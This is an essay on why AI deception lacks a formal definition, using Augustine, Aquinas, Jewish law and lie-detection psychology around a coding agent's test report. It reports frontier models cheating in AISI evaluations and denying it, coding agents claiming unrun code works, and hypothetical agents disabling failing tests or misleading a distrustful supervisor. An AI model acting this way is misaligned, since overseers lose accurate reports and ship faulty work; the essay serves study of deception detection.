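# Deception in AI: the missing formal theory and what theology, psychology and strategy can supply

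## What is deception, and why would engineers want a formal theory of it?

Deception is causing or sustaining a false belief in someone. People deceive with lies, true statements chosen to mislead, silence and decoys. Theologians, philosophers, psychologists and soldiers have long written about it. AI researchers took it up more recently, because language models now write reports that people act on, and some of those reports make the model's work look better than it was. Engineers want to detect such reports and to train models that don't write them. To do either, they need to know what counts as deception, and they do not agree on that.

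Tests from July 2026 show the difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave cybersecurity tasks to five frontier models, the most capable of their generation, from OpenAI and Anthropic. In each task the model had to find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated computer system while following certain rules. All five models broke the rules in some runs without being prompted to cheat, by searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines outside the exercise, or probing the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

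AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. Constantin (2026) writes in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most "would not admit they had done anything wrong". AISI's own account, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, is more careful. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was within the rules, which AISI thinks may have been "genuine misunderstanding". AISI also uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive.

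Suppose a model broke a rule and later denied it. For the denial to be a lie, the model must have believed that it broke the rule. If it had misunderstood the rule, the denial was false but not a lie. Many philosophers would add that the model must have wanted the questioner to believe the denial. The denial deceived the questioner only if the questioner believed it, which seems unlikely at AISI, where the staff had the full record of each run. We can't tell any of this from the wording of the denial. The models' written reasoning sometimes helps. AISI found cases where a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it. But The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases.

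### The test-report case

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision, runs ten tests on a program and two fail. It then reports to a human supervisor, who will decide whether to ship the program. It could report that "all ten tests pass", which is false, or that "the eight core tests pass", which is true but leaves the supervisor thinking that nothing is broken. Either way, the supervisor ships faulty software. If this is deception, the agent is the deceiver and the supervisor is the target.

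Lying is asserting what one believes to be false, though some definitions add an intention to deceive. "All ten tests pass" is a lie if the agent believes that two failed. "The eight core tests pass" is a misleading truth, a true statement that leads its hearer to a false belief. The agent could also leave the tests out of its report and let the supervisor assume that they passed, which would be an omission. Or it could misread the log and sincerely report ten passes, which would be an honest error. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, illustrate honest error with a tennis umpire who sees the ball with 99% accuracy, calls it in, and is wrong. The umpire meant the player to believe the call, and the player now believes something false, but this isn't deception because the umpire believed the call too.

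Truthfulness means saying what is true, and honesty means saying what one believes, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the words. An agent that misreads its log and reports its mistaken belief is honest but not truthful. An agent that reports "the eight core tests pass" is both honest and truthful, but it may still be deceiving its supervisor.

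### The traditional definition

In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), James Edwin Mahon surveys the philosophical definitions. The one he treats as traditional is roughly that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

The traditional definition has three parts: belief, intention and effect. The deceiver must think the target's belief is false, which excuses the umpire. The deceiver must also cause that belief on purpose. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul takes her to mean C. S. Lewis. Steffi has misled Paul by accident, which does not count as deceiving. Finally, the target must end up with the false belief. "Deceive", unlike "lie", is a success verb, so if the supervisor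 reruns the tests and sees the two failures, the agent has lied but has not deceived anyone.

The definition doesn't restrict what the agent says or require it to say anything, so it can cover misleading truths and omissions. The table below applies the definition to variants of the test-report case. The last column assumes that the agent wants the supervisor to believe all is well, and that the supervisor comes to believe it.

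| What the agent believes, and what it reports | Truthful? | Honest? | Lie? | Deception, traditionally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two failed (correct); "all ten tests pass" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two failed (correct); "the eight core tests pass" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two failed (correct); leaves the tests out | No statement | No statement | No | Yes, if the silence causes the false belief |
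| All ten passed (it misread the log); "all ten tests pass" | No | Yes | No | No |
| Two failed (an old log; all ten now pass); "all ten tests pass" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No belief (it never ran the tests, and two would fail); "all ten tests pass" | No | No | No | No |

Philosophers dispute every part of the traditional definition. Some hold that one can deceive by accident. Others point out that the definition covers only new false beliefs. It excludes the case where the supervisor already assumed that everything passed and the agent's report only sustained that assumption, so it is better to speak of causing or sustaining a false belief.

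The last row of the table probably matters most for software. In a revision by the philosopher Thomas Carson, which Mahon reports, the deceiver need only lack the belief that the claim is true. Mahon gives the example of a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe and convinces a woman that it is. If the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her under Carson's definition but not under the traditional one. An agent that says code passes tests it never ran is in the same position.

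Real agents do this. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of what they had done. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. Six of the nine came from tasks that asked for a new agent, and in four of those six the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, though the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The record can't show whether Sol believed that the program worked, believed that it didn't, or had no view, and the traditional definition and Carson's differ on the last case.

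Other evidence also shows errors leaning towards good news. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) labels 235 of the claims it classifies (69.3%) as overstated success. In one database task, the agent announced "All tasks complete" after two relevant tests had passed, although its code skipped the required indexes for some tables. Severe cases are rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents seriously misrepresented success in around 2% of sessions. We would expect a lean towards good news from an agent that is trying to mislead its supervisor, but also from one that has merely learned to end its work with a confident summary, so the lean alone doesn't show that an agent is being strategic.

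### What a formal theory would be for

A formal theory has exact definitions, quantities that one can measure, and results that one can derive from the definitions. Friedl and colleagues give a small example for honesty. Their agent holds credences, that is, degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, about a variable Y, given what it observes. An answer *y* is honest if and only if, for every possible value *ŷ*,

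Pr(Y = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = *ŷ* | observations),

where the probabilities are the agent's own. In words, the honest answer is the agent's best guess.

Writing the definition formally reveals choices that are easy to miss in ordinary language. If the agent's credence is 0.6 that all ten tests pass and 0.4 that two fail, then saying "all ten tests pass" without qualification counts as honest under this definition. A supervisor might reasonably object to this result, but they can now point to the particular inequality they disagree with, and someone could propose a better one.

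Exact definitions also permit proofs. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. That is useful to know before spending money on such a method. But the proof is about honesty, and its definition of honesty leaves out both the agent's intentions and the effect on the target, so "the eight core tests pass" would count as honest.

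A theory of deception would have three jobs to do.

The most basic reason to want a formal theory is labelling. Testing a detector requires examples already labelled as deceptive or not deceptive, and teams currently use different rules to label them. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, counts material misrepresentation in a conversation and ignores intent, on the grounds that a transcript cannot reveal it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) excludes ordinary mistakes and requires evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead. If an agent misreads its log and gives a false report, the first rule would presumably count the report as deception and the second would not. The same detector could therefore score well on one set of labels and badly on the other.

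*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses two coins to show the problem with ignoring intent. One coin decides whether a system says it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the result is a system that will trade and won't admit it. A label based only on the output counts this as deceit, although nothing in the system chose the outcome because of what the user would believe. The user is still as badly informed as if something had, so an auditor who cares mainly about harm has a fair reason to keep the label.

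One popular way to detect deception is to read a model's internal activations for signs that the model represents its own output as false. An article on *AI deception* from Ruhr University Bochum argues that this narrows deception to lying. It suggests looking instead for outputs that the model represents as producing a false belief in the person it is talking to. In the test-report case, a perfect detector of the first kind would catch "all ten tests pass" but miss "the eight core tests pass".

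The last job of a formal theory is to supply a training target. Training rewards whatever developers measure, and it is easy to measure the wrong thing. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put models under pressure to state something false, asked them neutral questions to establish what they believed, and counted a contradiction between the two as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). A developer who used accuracy as a stand-in for honesty would have seen improvement while the models became, if anything, more willing to lie. The benchmark deliberately covers only explicit falsehoods, not omissions. It also requires some way to tell what a model believes. Where researchers have none, honesty is "operationally undefined", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global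 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

### Who says that the theory is missing?

The people who say AI lacks a formal theory of deception are mostly those who have tried to supply one. In an early essay for IEEE Spectrum, *AI Deception*, the analyst Heather Roff argued that researchers needed a conceptual framework for the ways AI could deceive before they could propose defences. In 2023 Ward and colleagues wrote that there was "no overarching theory of deception for AI agents", judging the existing definitions in game theory and symbolic AI inadequate for agents that learn. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that there was still no computational theory able to explain the role of deception in societies where people and machines mix. Sarkadi also found 1,480 AI publications from 2000 to 2022 that mentioned deception in the title or abstract, against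 10,493 that mentioned trust. In November 2025 Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, in the survey *AI Deception*, still called the concept "an open question", with definitions that vary between disciplines.

These statements may slightly overstate the gap, because Ward and colleagues, Sarkadi, and the survey all go on to offer a definition or framework of their own, and stressing the gap helps justify it. They also describe somewhat different gaps, since Sarkadi wants an explanation of whole societies, while Ward and colleagues want a definition for single agents in games.

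*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes the opposing view. It adopts the definition by Ward and colleagues, which rests on cause and effect in a game, and treats it as already formal and testable without access to a model's internals. That seems half right, since several formal definitions exist. But Ward and colleagues warn that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions, and in September 2026 Shkolnikov argued that well-known experiments confuse a misleading output with a mechanism that aims to mislead. The field lacks a definition that most researchers accept and an agreed way to measure its terms.

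Nearly everyone who works on the problem borrows from older accounts of deception. Ward and colleagues build on Carson, Ren and colleagues take their definition of lying from Mahon, Sarkadi draws on psychology and intelligence analysis, and the survey's list of deceptive behaviours includes the feint, which comes partly from military strategy. Psychology is a science, and strategy is largely a professional literature for people who plan operations, so "the humanities" is a loose label for these sources. They also support their claims in different ways. Philosophers test definitions against imagined cases, psychologists run experiments on people, and strategists rely mostly on past campaigns, where successes may be better recorded than failures.

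## What do theologians and philosophers say a lie is?

Christian theologians argued over the definition of lying for centuries before modern philosophers did, and both groups tested their definitions on imagined cases. The theologians mostly agreed that someone lies when they say what they believe to be false in order to deceive. They disagreed about people who say what they believe to be false without intending to deceive, or who intend to deceive but say only what they believe to be true. Software may do one without the other quite often, so the old cases are worth working through.

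### Augustine and the road with robbers

In *On Lying*, written in about 395, the North African theologian Augustine of Hippo defines a liar as someone who "has one thing in his mind and utters another", in words or by any other sign. He says the liar has a double heart, because he holds back a thought he believes is true and expresses one he believes is false. Lying therefore depends on what the speaker believes rather than on whether the statement is true, so someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood has not lied, but someone who says something true while thinking it false has.

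In the test-report case, this covers the agent that relies on an old log and whose report of ten passes turns out to be true. But Augustine points out that such a speaker still deceives in one way, because the hearer wrongly thinks he believes what he says. This deception could matter more to the supervisor than the program does, since it affects whether to trust the agent's next report.

Augustine also says that people who treat the unknown as known are at fault even if they turn out to be right, but that their fault is rashness, not lying. An agent that reports ten passes without running its tests, because it assumes its code works, is rash in this sense. An agent with no belief about whether its code works is harder to classify, because Augustine's rash speaker believes what he says. Engineers would want separate labels for rashness and lying, because the remedies differ. Requiring the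 agent to attach a fresh test log would probably prevent most rashness, but an agent trying to mislead could look for a way around the requirement.

In the hardest cases, Augustine imagines two men who each know that robbers are waiting on a road, and that their hearer distrusts them and will believe the opposite of whatever they say. One wants to protect the hearer, so he says there are no robbers, and the hearer stays away. The other wants the hearer robbed, so he says there are robbers, and the hearer sets out. The first man says something false to prevent a false belief, while the second says something true to cause one. Augustine shows that which of them has lied depends on how lying is defined.

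| A lie is an utterance made with the will to... | Does the protector lie? | Does the betrayer lie? |
|---|---|---|
| say something false | Yes | No |
| deceive | No | Yes |
| bring about any falsehood, in the words or in the hearer's belief | Yes | Yes |
| say something false in order to deceive | No | No |

Augustine argues that harm can't settle which man lied, because some people have come to grief through learning the truth and others have been better off deceived. The protector could therefore be malicious and the betrayer kind. Augustine leaves the choice between the four definitions open here, but offers a rule that is safe under all of them, which is to say what you believe and to want your hearer to believe exactly that. Many years later, in *To Consentius, Against Lying*, he defined a lie as "a false signification with will of deceiving". This corresponds to the bottom row of the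 table, and neither man lies under this definition.

An agent could behave like the betrayer. Suppose the supervisor has caught it making so many false reports that she now assumes the opposite of whatever it reports. If the agent believes that two tests fail but wants the software to ship, it should report the failures, because she will conclude that the tests pass. A detector that compares the report with the agent's belief would detect no deception.

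Few supervisors would believe the opposite of what an agent reports, but engineers could tell the agent in some runs that its supervisor will do so, and in others that she will trust the report. An agent that is steering her beliefs should change what it says between the two conditions, while one that has learned to end on good news should not. The result would still be hard to interpret, because an agent that becomes more careful when distrusted would also switch to "two tests fail".

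### Aquinas and the three kinds of falsehood

In the question on *Lying* in his *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas separates three things that usually occur together: material falsehood, where the statement is false; formal falsehood, where the speaker intends to state something false; and the intention to deceive. An agent that misreads its log produces only material falsehood. An agent that says "the eight core tests pass" in order to mislead intends to deceive, but apparently commits neither kind of falsehood.

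Aquinas holds that the essence of lying is formal falsehood, the will to say something false. He thinks we should classify voluntary acts by what the will aims at. Whether the words turn out to be false is incidental, because that depends partly on the world. Brower (2023), in *Aquinas on the Nature of Lying*, gives an example set in 1942. Nazis search for Jews at your door, and you tell them there are none in the house. You believe a family is still hiding there, but the family has just left. Brower argues that you lied, rather than tried to lie and failed, because lying ought to be something we control and not a matter of luck.

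For Aquinas, too, a lie doesn't require an intention to deceive, though his reason is different. Lies naturally tend to deceive, but something can have a tendency even when the effect doesn't occur. He compares this to a heavy object held up in the air, which is still heavy even though it isn't falling. Likewise, a person who states a falsehood with no hope of fooling anyone has still lied.

Brower turns this into two definitions:

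- S asserts *p* if and only if S performs some observable action with the intention of expressing *p*.
- S lies if and only if S asserts *p* and believes that *p* is false.

These definitions are convenient for an engineer because they mention only the agent, so one can label a report as a lie without asking what the supervisor came to believe. They are also close to the form that a logician needs, with one operator for belief and another for intention. The intention they require is to express something rather than to deceive, and Aquinas thinks that only a reasoning creature can intend to express anything. Animals reveal things by instinct, as a vervet monkey does in Brower's example when its bark alerts the group to a predator. Someone who doubts that a language model means anything by its reports could put them in the same class as the bark.

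Aquinas also argues that lying is always wrong, even to save a life, because words are by nature signs of what is in the mind and it is a misuse of them to signify what is not there. A developer could adopt the simple rule that a model must never assert what it doesn't believe, but the rule doesn't help them find out what the model believes. Aquinas didn't need to explain how to do that because his readers could consult their own minds, whereas a developer has to judge a model's beliefs from outside.

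### Must a liar intend to deceive?

Many modern philosophers agree with the later Augustine that every lie involves an intention to deceive. The main counterexamples are bald-faced lies, which are falsehoods that the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe. In Brower's version, you are on trial for a crime you committed. You think the judge and jurors all know you did it but will convict you only if you confess. You say "I am innocent." You can't be trying to deceive anyone, since you think that's impossible, yet you seem to be lying. The same goes for a child who tells her parents she didn't steal some gum when she knows that they know she did.

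Some philosophers have responded by weakening the intention that lying requires. According to Donald Davidson, whom Brower quotes, liars need not want to be believed, and might even expect the hearer to believe the opposite, as on Augustine's road. They need only intend to represent themselves as believing what they don't, and to keep that intention hidden. But the defendant in the courtroom thinks everyone can see through the denial, and so has nothing left to hide.

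Another response is that the defendant hasn't asserted anything. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, asserting something means trying to give one's hearers a belief, or at least some evidence for one. A person who is sure that nobody will count their words as evidence can't be trying to do that. Brower finds this implausible, because the child who shakes her head certainly seems to be asserting that she didn't take the gum, and few parents would hesitate to call it a lie. He admits that these intuitions are debatable, and his argument, which defends Aquinas, depends on readers sharing them.

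Nobody believes what the defendant says, but saying it keeps the defendant out of prison. An agent's report can also have an effect without being believed. Suppose the supervisor has read the log and knows about the two failures, but a release script ships the program whenever the report contains the words "all ten tests pass". If the agent writes those words, the faulty program ships even though no one is deceived.

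Aquinas's definition of lying therefore looks more useful to engineers than its rival, because it counts this report as a lie. It can't replace a definition of deception, because no person in the example has acquired a false belief. A data set that uses one label for both lying and deception will mislabel either the release script or "the eight core tests pass".

### When is a false statement an assertion?

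If a lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, then which statements are lies depends on what counts as an assertion. Augustine sets jokes aside at the start of *On Lying*, because the joker's tone shows that he means no deceit. Aquinas is stricter and treats humorous lying as a kind of lying, though a less serious one.

Aquinas's followers still disagree about what counts as a lie. Austriaco (2025), in *Not Every Deliberately Willed Spoken Falsehood Is a Lie*, begins by recalling that someone asked him "How are you doing?" when he had just arrived in the United States as a student. He answered that he was unwell, and learned from the uncomfortable look he got that the question was only a greeting. Aquinas's rule appears to make "Pretty good, thank you" a lie whenever the speaker is ill. Austriaco, now a Dominican priest, thinks ordinary believers are right to reject that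 conclusion.

Austriaco blames the assumption that speech has one main purpose, to reveal the speaker's mind. He challenges it with speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin began in the 1950s. Austin separated the literal content of an utterance from what the speaker does in making it and from its effect on hearers. People use sentences to greet, promise, encourage and command as well as to assert, and Austriaco holds that only an assertion can be a lie. A patient who feels well but tells the doctor that he feels sick is lying, while a colleague who feels sick but says "I'm well" as a greeting in the corridor is not. A sentence can also combine an assertion with another act. A librarian who announces that the library is closing is both stating a fact and asking people to leave, so the announcement is a lie if the library isn't closing.

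Austriaco then extends the argument to spies. In the party game Balderdash, players invent definitions of obscure words to fool one another, and nobody thinks they are lying. He proposes that wartime spies, undercover police officers and a Dutch householder hiding Jews from the Gestapo are playing a similar game. Each side expects deceit from the other, he argues, so neither is making assertions and what they say can't be a lie.

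Other Thomists disagree. Christopher Tollefsen allows bluffing in games and war, but only with true statements, because he thinks a false assertion damages the speaker's integrity and the community between people. John Skalko accepts that speech has several purposes but holds that none of the others may ever override the purpose of conveying what is on one's mind. He adds that if it is impossible for the householder to lie to the Gestapo officer, it is also impossible for her to tell him the truth. Austriaco answers that the context can change within a conversation. If the officer asks whether it is lunchtime, they have stepped out of the game, and a false answer would be a lie.

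The argument about greetings seems right, but the extension to spies is much less convincing. Balderdash players have agreed to the rules, but the householder's "there is nobody here" protects the family only if the officer takes it as a statement of fact, and the same is true of a double agent's report. It can also be hard to know when the game has stopped. Augustine wrote *Against Lying* to dissuade Catholics from posing as members of a secretive sect, the Priscillianists, to expose them. He warned that a convert won over by this trick would ask how he could know they weren't still deceiving him.

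This dispute matters for coding agents, which may have merely learned to finish with a confident summary. If so, "All tasks complete" might be a sign-off, more like a greeting than a claim. Austriaco's account still doesn't excuse it, because he requires both sides to understand what kind of exchange they are in, and the supervisor reads it as a claim.

He also suggests a remedy. By swearing to tell the truth, a witness declares that everything they say next is an assertion. Developers could similarly designate certain fields of a report as assertions and exempt fiction, role play and rough drafts. Auditors would then know which sentences to check, and a false statement in those fields could no longer be excused on the grounds that it wasn't an assertion.

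### Misleading truths and secret meanings

In Genesis, Abraham tells a king that his wife Sarah is his sister, because he fears that someone will kill him to take her. She is his half-sister. Augustine defends Abraham, arguing that he hid part of the truth but did not lie, since he said nothing false. Aquinas agrees, and permits prudent concealment in general. By this standard, "the eight core tests pass" is not a lie if those tests do pass, even if the speaker leaves out something relevant.

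Brower tries to show that such statements can fit the definition of lying. If someone invites you to the cinema and you reply "I've got to work", you imply that you can't come without saying so. Grice called this conversational implicature. On Brower's view, if Abraham wanted the king to conclude that Sarah was not his wife, he indirectly asserted it and so lied. The agent that says "the eight core tests pass" would likewise have indirectly asserted that nothing important is broken.

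Brower goes further and claims that every intentionally deceptive assertion must contain an untruthful one, because you have to express the falsehood you want people to believe. Augustine's betrayer looks like a counterexample. He wants the hearer to believe that there are no robbers, but he doesn't express this even indirectly. He says that there are robbers and relies on the hearer not believing him. Still, Brower's proposal would work for most reports. An auditor could list what a report states and implies, and compare each item with what the agent believes. The auditor would need a rule for deciding what a report implies, and people will disagree about that.

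Some Catholic writers on moral cases, known as casuists, used unspoken meanings to clear speakers of lying. Equivocation means using words that have two senses and letting the hearer pick the wrong one. In mental reservation, the speaker says part of a sentence aloud and silently adds the rest. Theologians call the reservation strict if nothing in the words or circumstances would let the hearer discover the addition.

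*A Decree Made at Rome, The Second of March, 1679* lists 65 propositions that Pope Innocent XI condemned. According to proposition 26, a man who swears that he did not do something he did is neither a liar nor a perjurer, provided that he secretly means some other act or another way of doing it, or secretly adds some other truth. Under proposition 27, he may do this whenever it is useful for protecting life, honour or property, or for any other act of virtue. The hostile preface to the English edition gives the example of a witness who knew about the murder of Sir Edmund Berry Godfrey, a London magistrate, but could swear that he knew nothing of it by silently adding "so as to tell you".

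If a lie is a mismatch between speech and mind, and the complete sentence includes the part the speaker adds silently, then speech and mind agree, and the casuists are right that the speaker hasn't lied. Innocent banned the propositions as "at least scandalous and pernicious in practice", on pain of excommunication. The preface criticises this wording for not calling them wrong in themselves. The decree also contains no explanation of where the casuists' reasoning fails.

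The mistake is presumably to let speakers decide privately what their words mean, because then no statement ever has to be a lie. For example, an agent might disable two failing tests out of ten, write "all the enabled tests pass" in its reasoning, and then report that "all ten tests pass". The report is true if the private qualification is added. An auditor should therefore judge the report by what a competent reader would take it to mean. A qualification that appears in the reasoning but not in the report counts against the agent, because it suggests that the agent knew the unqualified statement was false.

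### Deceiving without false words

Jewish law approaches deception from the hearer's side. It prohibits *geneivat da'at*, which Etzion's *Geneivat Daat* translates as "stealing of the mind" and which covers many ways of giving a false impression. The main source is a page of the Talmud on which the sage Shmuel forbids deceiving anyone, Jewish or not. An English translation is available from Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts.

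Most of the examples involve no false statement. A host may not open a barrel of wine for a guest if he has already sold the barrel to a shopkeeper, unless he tells the guest. A visitor may not bring a mourner a nearly empty wine jug that looks like a generous gift, and nobody may send a barrel of wine with oil floating on top to pass it off as oil. One man who received such a barrel invited guests to share the oil, and killed himself from shame when he found the wine. Usually the harm is slight. The host's guest, for example, gets his wine and only gives the host some unearned gratitude.

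An AI agent can do the equivalent of putting oil on top of wine. Its report might open with eight green ticks and leave the two failures to the last page of an attachment. Every sentence would be true and nothing would be missing, but a busy supervisor would still think that the program works. This would not be a lie under Augustine's or Aquinas's definition, unless one accepts Brower's idea of indirect assertions, but the concept of *geneivat da'at* covers it directly.

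The prohibition has limits. The host may open the barrel if he would have opened it for that guest anyway, since the guest's impression is then correct. It also matters who is responsible for the mistake. Torah In Motion's *Chulin 94* tells of the sage Mar Zutra, who wrongly assumed that two colleagues, Rava and Rav Safra, had come out specially to greet him. When Rav Safra corrected him, Rava objected that this had only hurt Mar Zutra's feelings, and that they had no duty to correct him because he had deceived himself. Jewish law follows Rava. OU Torah's *Chullin* covers a similar ruling that when an announcement of meat for sale left out a defect, buyers who could have asked had misled themselves.

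Rava's rule is too lenient for a coding agent. Nobody had asked Rava for a report, and Mar Zutra wasn't about to act on his mistake. A supervisor relies on the agent to report failures, so the agent can't excuse its silence by saying that she could have asked. But it is reasonable to ask auditors Rava's question of whether the hearer had good grounds for the false conclusion. Without a test like this, an agent would be responsible for every careless reading of its reports.

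In a passage that Sefaria's *Geneivat Da'at* translates, the twelfth-century jurist Maimonides requires people's words to match what is in their hearts and also forbids them to deceive others. Engineers could keep both requirements and measure them separately. The ban on deception is in some ways easier to measure, because it depends on what readers come to believe, and a team can ask them. The team could show a coding agent's report to a few dozen programmers, ask each whether any tests failed, and compare the answers with the test log. A high error rate would show that the report misleads people, but not whether the agent had honestly misread the log.

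## What has psychology found out about how people deceive and detect deception?

Psychologists have mostly avoided defining deception. In a typical experiment, they tell some people to lie and others to tell the truth, so they know which statements are lies without needing a definition. They then compare how the two groups behave, or ask other people to guess who is lying. Across several hundred of these experiments, liars behave much like people telling the truth, and people guessing who is lying do only slightly better than chance.

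### Do liars give themselves away?

People around the world think that liars fidget and avoid eye contact. In 1969 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen offered a possible explanation. They argued that liars have to hide feelings such as guilt and anxiety, and that these feelings leak out through the body. According to *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the theory implies that the legs and feet should give a liar away more than the face does, because people control their faces more carefully.

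In *Cues to Deception* (2003), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 cues, or behaviours that might differ between liars and truth-tellers, using 1,338 estimates. Liars tended to give fewer details, tell less plausible stories and seem a little more tense. But many behaviours, including eye contact, had little or no link with lying, and the median effect was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. If a cue follows a bell curve in both groups and its average differs by that much, a randomly chosen liar will show more of it than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 53% of the time.

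Even these small effects may be exaggerated. A small experiment usually reaches statistical significance only when chance makes the effect look big. Journals prefer significant results, so the average published estimate is too high. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, simulated this process and concluded that nobody can tell from the existing literature whether a given cue is real or a false positive. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* goes further and concludes that we can't detect deceit by watching how people behave.

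Combining several cues doesn't seem to solve the problem. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* describes research by the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke on public appeals, some made by people who turned out to be murderers. In an early study, a combination of raised eyebrows, smiles, fewer words and tentative language predicted with 90% accuracy who was truthful. When ten Brinke tried the same signs on new cases, they failed. The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks this is typical of the field, where researchers often fit a model to one set of lies and seldom check it on another.

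Some psychologists think it is too early to give up on cues. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* points out that nearly all the studies in the 2003 meta-analysis date from 1970 to 1997, when researchers concentrated on voice and body language and often studied lies about feelings. It argues that what people say contains valid cues, at least when they describe events from their own lives. Methods that score verbal content have sometimes averaged around 70% accuracy. Levine, who is generally scathing about cues, accepts that liars' tendency to give fewer details is probably the best-documented cue. So listening to what people say is more promising than watching them. But many honest people also give few details, so an average difference between liars and truth-tellers is weak evidence about any individual.

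### How well do people spot lies?

In Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of 206 documents and 24,483 judges, people correctly judged whether a statement was a lie or the truth 54% of the time on average, when guessing would have given them 50%. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaged above 60%, and the best group reached 73%. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements of about 52 seconds each, made by 16 strangers. The meta-analysis leaves out judges who had special training, used a polygraph or already knew the speaker.

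Experience doesn't seem to make people much better at detecting lies. When police officers, psychiatrists, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies judged the same statements as other people, they did no better. People who watched silent video did worst, with about 50.5% accuracy. Those who read a transcript did about as well as those who could both see and hear the speaker. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who has to judge an AI agent's written report, because a face and voice would probably not have helped them much.

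Bond and DePaulo warn against dismissing the 54% accuracy rate entirely. Judges rate truths as more honest than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than around 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. That difference may matter to a psychologist, but it does little to help someone decide whether to believe a particular person.

People may be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong cues, or because there are too few good cues to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, compared the cues that sway judges with the cues that go with lying. They concluded that the main problem is the shortage of good cues, though judges do rely on some strange ones and tend to think people are lying if they seem incompetent. On their account, making liars behave less like truth-tellers would help more than teaching judges what to look for.

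The experiments also remove most of what people use to detect lies in ordinary life. Judges have to decide on the spot, with no chance to gather more information. When researchers asked people how they had discovered real lies, hardly anyone mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. People had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence, someone else or a confession.

### Truth-default theory

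Bond and DePaulo's judges averaged 54% accuracy, but they correctly judged about 61% of the truths and only 48% of the lies, because they leaned towards believing what they heard. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, calls this difference the veracity effect. Under Levine's truth-default theory, it occurs because people presume others are honest until something gives them a reason for suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction. This presumption is usually correct, because most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, but it makes people easy to deceive when someone does try.

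The veracity effect means that a judge's overall accuracy depends on how many of the statements are lies, which psychologists call the base rate. Levine and Hee Sun Park put this in a formula:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

Suppose a judge correctly identifies 70% of truths and 40% of lies. If half the statements are true, the judge scores 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%. If nine in ten are true, the score rises to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%, although the judge is no better at telling lies from truths. Someone who believed every statement in this second case would score 90% but detect no lies.

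The judge's accusations also become less reliable as lies become rarer. Out of 100 statements, ten of them lies, this judge catches four of the lies and wrongly doubts 27 of the 90 truths. Only four of the 31 accusations, or 13%, are correct. If half the statements were lies, 57% of the accusations would be correct. Most experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies, so their headline figures are a poor guide to settings where lying is rare. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data in light of this problem.

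Levine and colleagues have tested the formula by varying the share of lies, and accuracy changed in a straight line, as they predicted. The formula is a weighted average, so it is true by arithmetic. The experiments test whether judges' accuracy on truths and their accuracy on lies each stay the same when the mix changes. If people noticed that they were hearing mostly lies and became more suspicious, overall accuracy would no longer change in a straight line.

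Telling people to be suspicious doesn't solve the problem either. Levine recalls that when he and the communication researcher Steven McCornack warned people about possible deception in early experiments, the bias towards belief shrank but didn't disappear. Suspicious judges catch more lies, but they also reject more truths. Comparing studies, Bond and DePaulo likewise found that groups that judged lies more accurately tended to judge truths less accurately (a correlation of −0.53).

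The veracity effect is well established, but Levine's explanation of it is more open to dispute. Some psychologists think that people have no default and simply use what they know. On this view, when the cues are poor, people rely on their sense of how often others lie, which favours belief in most settings. This would also explain why some people who work where lying is common lean towards disbelief. The two accounts are hard to separate in a laboratory, because asking someone whether a statement is a lie may be enough to stop them believing it by default.

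### Four ways to mislead

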